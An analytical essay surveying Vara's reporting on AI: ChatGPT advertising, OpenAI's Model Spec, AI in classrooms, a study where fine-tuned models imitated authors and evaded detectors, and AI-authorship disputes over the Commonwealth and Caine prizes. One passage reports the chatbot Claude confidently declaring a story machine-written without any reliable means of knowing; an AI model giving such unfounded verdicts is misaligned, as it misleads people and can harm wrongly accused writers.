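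Seven months later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month tier, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). The company promised to label the ads clearly, separate them from answers and keep them away from sensitive subjects. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, according to Olson's *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026). Olson attributed the change to money, since OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025, and wrote that Google was preparing ads for its chatbot too. By June 2026 the test had reached Canada, according to David Fewer's *Advertising Will Change AI*.

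Vara had identified the conditions that mattered: a free product, impatient investors and a possible stock market listing. She got the result right, although two companies are a small sample and many technology firms have grown rich by selling software or phones.

Vara's darker prediction was that ChatGPT would use what people tell it about their marriages and jobs to advise them how to spend their time and money, and it is too early to tell whether she was right. The early ads were much simpler. *I Don't Hate ChatGPT Ads*, a MediaPost column, describes a small sponsored card below the answer and clearly separate from it. This is only slightly reassuring given Vara's history of Facebook, which already carried ads when it began using people's friendships to target them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI, made a similar comparison in *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

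### A character and its point of view

In October 2025 Vara argued in The Atlantic that ChatGPT is a fictional character without a real author. This appears to be the essay that Longreads says is about a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. The idea explains how people can become attached to a chatbot without being stupid, since readers have always had feelings about characters. But a novelist decides what a character says and can answer for it, whereas nobody at OpenAI chooses the sentences ChatGPT produces for a particular user.

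The phrase "without a real author" slightly understates OpenAI's responsibility, though. The company publishes a long guide to how its models should behave. Although its staff don't write the models' responses, they decide what sort of personality to aim for and write something close to a character sketch.

Vara wrote about that guide in December, in *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, also for The Atlantic. A relative had emailed to praise how thoughtfully she had balanced AI's benefits in an interview. The email was plainly AI-written and misrepresented her views, which had been critical. She then looked at OpenAI's guide, which had always told its models to "assume an objective point of view". In September 2025 OpenAI added that the ideal assistant draws inspiration from the history of innovation, and from how technology has "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential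 for growth". Vara objected that technology has also done harm and that some people have gained more from it than others.

Vara drew on the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, whose 2007 book *Objectivity* compares objectivity to a contraption soldered together from mismatched parts, according to a notice from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2025). If people built the idea over time, a powerful company can try to rebuild it. Vara had already told Write or Die that no communication is objective, including news articles in The New York Times. So her objection has to be that OpenAI presents ChatGPT's point of view as neutral, not simply that ChatGPT has one. The word "consistently" supports her because it makes an optimist's opinion read as historical fact.

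This is stronger evidence than the Altman exchange because OpenAI wrote the sentence itself. But OpenAI added it after *Searches* came out, so it can't explain what ChatGPT did in the book. The guide, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), contains both firm rules and defaults that users or developers can override, and a line about inspiration may have very little effect in practice. To find out how much the models' answers changed, someone would have to compare answers from before and after the addition.

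### Classrooms

Vara's September 2025 investigation for Businessweek looked at AI in schools. According to Vara's own summary, big technology companies and school districts were pushing AI into classrooms although research on whether or how it works was inconclusive.

Vara had made the same point about timing more generally to Counter Craft, saying that well-funded products spread before anyone knows their effects. Solid research linking heavy social media use to anxiety and depression in teenagers, she said, came long after the teenagers had their accounts. She also mentioned a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon in which workers said that generative AI had hurt their ability to think critically. That study relies on adults' reports of their own thinking at work, so its results may not apply to children learning to write. With the research inconclusive, the schools were testing AI on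 their pupils without knowing its effects. Some uses may well help pupils, and the research doesn't establish that AI harms them, but a district that can't say what it expects to gain has a weak case for hurrying.

### Reviewers, and a charge of hypocrisy

Most reviewers liked Vara's own writing better than the chatbot's. Jain thought the ChatGPT sections became a gimmick and wasn't sure whether Vara meant them to show that AI would never replace human art. Hans, in Alta, found them forced and said their "unremarkable AIspeak" buried her insights. He also thought the closing survey, with its unidentified speakers, read like a social media feed. Lalami was also annoyed at first, but changed her mind when she reached the survey, because the richness of the women's answers showed how bland the chatbot had been.

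Lalami is probably right about the purpose of the dull prose, and Jain and Hans are probably right about its drawbacks. Dull prose can make a point about dullness in a page or two, but Vara includes much more than that. The conversations are worth including when something happens in them, as when Altman becomes a visionary.

The more personal objection is that Vara keeps using the products she condemns, which she doesn't deny. She told Khosla that she would like to claim some moral authority for her habits but that the products are useful to her, and that she lets Amazon store her orders because it makes reordering easier. Vara agrees with critics that the companies exploit us, and with the companies that we choose their products. She made herself the book's main character to show how both are true. She told Counter Craft that admitting she has a choice is a start towards choosing differently.

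This answers the charge of hypocrisy but works less well as a plan. Vara's shopping at Amazon doesn't make its warehouses any safer or more dangerous, and a critic who had never wanted anything from these companies couldn't explain their hold on everyone else. But she told PEN America that she had wondered whether using the products for her own purposes might free her from complicity, and the Amazon reviews suggest that it doesn't. Some of her readers went further than she had. Several wrote that they had cancelled Amazon Prime, and one had stopped asking ChatGPT for intimate advice.

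### Remedies and other dangers

Vara thinks Emami's arguments for avoiding Amazon are sound but that only government regulation could produce a lasting solution. She cites Wikipedia as a different kind of technology, since anyone can read or edit it and it makes no profit from its users' personal information. She concedes, though, that its contributors are disproportionately white, male and English-speaking. She tells other writers that no single future is inevitable.

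*Searches* closes by asking how governments might limit technology companies' wealth and power, and how people might fund technology that doesn't exploit them, but Vara hasn't backed a particular law. Hitzig was more specific about advertising and data. One of her models is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

Vara has also written about AI's bias, false information and threat to writers' jobs, and has said that its effect on the climate troubles her. She has said very little about AI systems escaping human control. None of the articles she lists on her website is about this, although OpenAI's guide, which she criticised in December, lists a model pursuing the wrong goal as one of its main categories of risk. This doesn't necessarily mean that she dismisses the danger. She describes chatbots as machines without goals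 of their own, so it is natural for her to worry about their owners' goals instead, and she prefers to write about what she can report.

She comes closest in the Guardian essay, where she quotes Altman telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 about the possible benefits of an AI agent "fully integrated with the United States government". Such an agent resembles the Algo in *The Immortal King Rao*, though nobody loses control of the machine in that story.

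## Can readers or software tell AI fiction from human fiction?

In December 2025, Vara published an essay in The New Yorker about a language model fine-tuned on her books. The model imitated her style, and she quizzed seven readers to see whether they could tell its passages from hers. None identified more than half of the passages correctly. Two years earlier, ChatGPT had given her little but clichés.

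Seven readers are too few to measure much, but the essay also drew on a far larger experiment. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of the required content. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

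In a second stage, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose.

Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate test, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The paper gives the figures for fine-tuned AI, and those for prompted AI follow from its odds ratios.

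| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |

Vara's essay gives the 58 percent figure as almost two-thirds. The difference probably comes from the odds ratio, which is 1.87. This ratio divides the odds of readers picking the AI excerpt by the odds of their picking the human one. Since one excerpt wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, which corresponds to 58 percent. Reading 1.87 as the ordinary odds gives 65 percent. The margin of error also extends down to about 52 percent, so the experts' preference on quality was slight, unlike their preference on style.

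The human writers in this experiment were imitating other authors. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Atwood better than an MFA student can, for a page or so, not that it writes better than Atwood. But these models are now old, and the imitation was cheap. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of unedited text cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

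The researchers also ran the excerpts through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram, the best known, caught 97 percent of the excerpts that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of those written by fine-tuned models. Clichés explained part of the difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote Vara's complaint that ChatGPT's voice is "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and fine-tuning seems to have removed much of what she disliked.

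### If readers like it

Vara inferred that authors can't stop AI fiction if readers prefer it. In April 2025 she had already written a Businessweek profile of a startup that wants to use AI to make what she calls "infinitely customizable literature". Its backers include major Silicon Valley investors and past and present executives of the five biggest publishers.

The experiment doesn't fully support this inference. Readers weren't told which excerpts were AI-generated, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say they don't know whether the preference would hold if the excerpts were labeled. People also choose novels because they know the author or because a friend liked the book, and a blind comparison of two short excerpts doesn't account for those reasons. Still, a low enough price might persuade readers to buy AI-generated novels.

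The law may also help authors. The same paper argues that courts shouldn't treat fine-tuning a model on one author's books in order to imitate them as fair use, the American exception to copyright. Courts may not agree, but if they did, the cheap imitations that did best in the experiment would become legally risky to sell.

A follow-up paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that many writers, after being told they had preferred the AI's work, began to locate the value of writing in its process and intention rather than the quality of the prose. Vara had defined writing in much the same way before the experiment, which suggests that this view isn't just a reaction to the result. But the text may not show how a story was made, so readers who care about that need another way to find out.

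### The Commonwealth Prize

Much of Vara's reporting in 2026 was about AI text that, unlike GPT-3's part in "Ghosts", had not been disclosed. In March she wrote in The Atlantic about how AI was creeping into major newspapers. She then wrote about the literary magazine Granta, and in June she defended the em dash in The New York Times because many people now take it as a sign of AI. In September she profiled Pangram in Businessweek.

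Granta had published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for years. According to The Free Press (2026), readers and judges cut the 7,806 entries for 2026 to 200, then 25, then five. The five stories appeared on 12 May. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts that on 18 May Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted an accusation of AI use against the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Other readers then pointed out strained metaphors and formulaic rhythms.

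According to *The Latest AI Writing Controversy Is Different* (2026), a summary of Vara's May article, she saw the case as new because authors were no longer admitting that they had used a bot. Nazir said that his story came from a childhood memory. Without a confession, people have to argue from the text.

Vara asked a research scientist at Pangram to test all 75 regional winners since 2012. Scroll.in reports that the detector flagged none from before 2025 and three from 2025 or later, including Nazir's. Chakrabarty, the computer scientist behind the New Yorker experiment, traced several of Nazir's phrases to online fan fiction. The shared phrases are weaker evidence than the Pangram result, since human writers also pick up phrases from what they read.

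Granta's own check was worse. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the magazine had asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had generated the story, and Claude replied that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided. As *Ai writing granta commonwealth prize* (2026) points out, Claude isn't a detector and can write a confident paragraph about a story's origins without any reliable way to determine them.

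The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the allegations, found them unfounded and gave Nazir the overall prize. Granta stopped publishing the winners. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objected that the testing had used the authors' stories without their express permission. Vara might have some sympathy with this objection, since she dropped a chapter of *Searches* because it used other people's tweets. But testing a published story is a much smaller imposition than reprinting it or training a model on it, and testing would probably detect few writers who had used AI if it required their consent.

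### Two kinds of mistake

A detector can miss AI text, or it can flag human text as AI-written, which is called a false positive. A low rate of one error doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other. For example, a program that never flagged anything would have no false positives but would miss every AI story.

Pangram had no false positives in the Chakrabarty experiment, but it missed nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts. Pangram's failure to flag a text is therefore poor evidence that a human wrote it, at least if the author could have fine-tuned a model. A flag is much better evidence of AI writing, though how much better depends on the false-positive rate and on how many texts people check.

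If humans wrote all 7,806 Commonwealth entries, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts would flag about 78 innocent writers, in a contest with five winners. At Pangram's stated rate of about one in 10,000, the expected number of false flags is 0.8. Screening every entry would be indefensible with the first detector but might be reasonable with Pangram if someone investigated each flag.

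The share of entries written by AI also affects what proportion of accusations are false. If chatbots wrote 5 percent of the entries from ordinary prompts, a detector that caught 97 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 379 entries correctly and 74 wrongly. About one accusation in six would be false. If the AI entries all came from fine-tuned models and the detector caught 3 percent of them, it would flag about 12 correctly and still flag 74 wrongly.

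Outside tests of Pangram have been encouraging, but they can't easily confirm a false-positive rate as low as one in 10,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 150 human excerpts, and a detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of human texts would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size.

Critics also worry about which writers detectors wrongly flag. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) cites a 2023 Stanford study in which many detectors consistently misclassified English by non-native writers as AI-generated. Kejera relies on that research to call detectors biased. But the research predates Pangram, and according to NPR most studies of Pangram have found no false positives of this kind. The Stanford finding is a good reason to test new detectors on many varieties of English, but it isn't evidence that Pangram has the same fault.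 The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, still advises against accusing anyone based only on a detector's result, because even the best detectors make mistakes.

### The Caine Prize

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026, according to Brittle Paper's *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy* (2026). His story, "The Blue Fighter", published the year before in The Shallow Tales Review, is about a father who quits his civil-service job during Zimbabwe's hyperinflation and spends the family's money on exotic fish.

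On 11 October The Atlantic published Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". She had run Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter" through Pangram, along with the 25 earlier Caine winners and other writing by Kundizeza. Pangram flagged almost all of the story, apart from an excerpt from another author's poem, and none of the earlier winners. Vara also disliked the story, calling it "maudlin and full of tired tropes" (quoted in allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It*, 2026) and writing that its narrator "has all the personality of a chatbot".

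Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) first described Vara as claiming that Kundizeza had used AI. Later the same day, Literary Hub changed this to say she had suggested that he probably had. The second version is closer to her headline, but the difference may not have mattered to Kundizeza, who was five days into the biggest success of his career.

Kundizeza denied it on X two days later. He said the story was entirely his own work, drew on his family's life and had gone through normal editing. He also rejected the comparison with his earlier writing, arguing that authors change styles and may improve a good deal in five years or more. In an Associated Press interview included in ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he suggested that the technology was biased against people like him who write about their own cultures.

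The Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and literary events, listed Kundizeza with Nazir and two other writers as Black authors targeted by such scandals. One of them, the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, lost his place on the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt in September after an investigation, although he too denied using AI. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine". She later told NPR that the bias was racism.

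Vara's method answers part of this charge. She tested every winner of the Caine Prize rather than only a writer she suspected, and Pangram passed 25 of them. But every Caine winner is African, so her choice of prize meant that any accusation would fall on an African writer. Running the same test on prizes whose winners are mostly white would show whether the pattern comes from the writing or from which prizes people choose to test.

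The Caine Prize announced the result of its review on 11 November. It said its staff had interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine, and an independent digital-forensics investigator had analysed the metadata of his drafts. The four Word documents from before the final submission represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had worked on the story from April to June 2025, which included long exchanges with the poet who inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the board let the award stand.

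The prize also said that detection tools alone cannot reliably determine authorship. For 2027, it will require declarations about AI from publishers who submit stories and from shortlisted writers. It will also give judges guidance and publish a complaints procedure. Kundizeza said he was relieved and that the episode had been unnecessary, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*.

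The Atlantic stood by the article in a statement to NPR, published on 5 December. The magazine said it didn't take such a suggestion lightly, but argued that when one of the most accurate detectors rates a winner as almost entirely AI and all 25 previous winners as human, "it is in the public interest to raise the possibility" that the detector is right.

Earlier winners are a useful comparison because most of them wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram correctly classified their stories and the older Commonwealth stories as human. Together these are more than 70 pieces of prize-winning fiction, many of them African or Caribbean, so Pangram clearly doesn't routinely flag such writing. But 70 stories are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent, and Pangram may have been trained on some of the older ones as examples of human writing.

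The story's style adds less evidence of AI authorship than it seems to. Pangram and a good reader may both be reacting to the same clichés, in which case their judgments aren't independent. People also write maudlin stories and win prizes for them. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist who studies English literature, read the story and said it sounded human.

The review instead looked at evidence of how the story was written. Drafts and timestamps can't rule out every use of AI, since a person can paste in generated text and spend hours editing it, and the prize had an interest in keeping its winner. Still, months of drafts and correspondence are what one would expect if Kundizeza wrote the story himself, and nobody has produced evidence from outside the text that he didn't. Pangram's result was a good reason to ask him for his drafts, but it didn't justify a headline saying that his story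 seemed to be AI.
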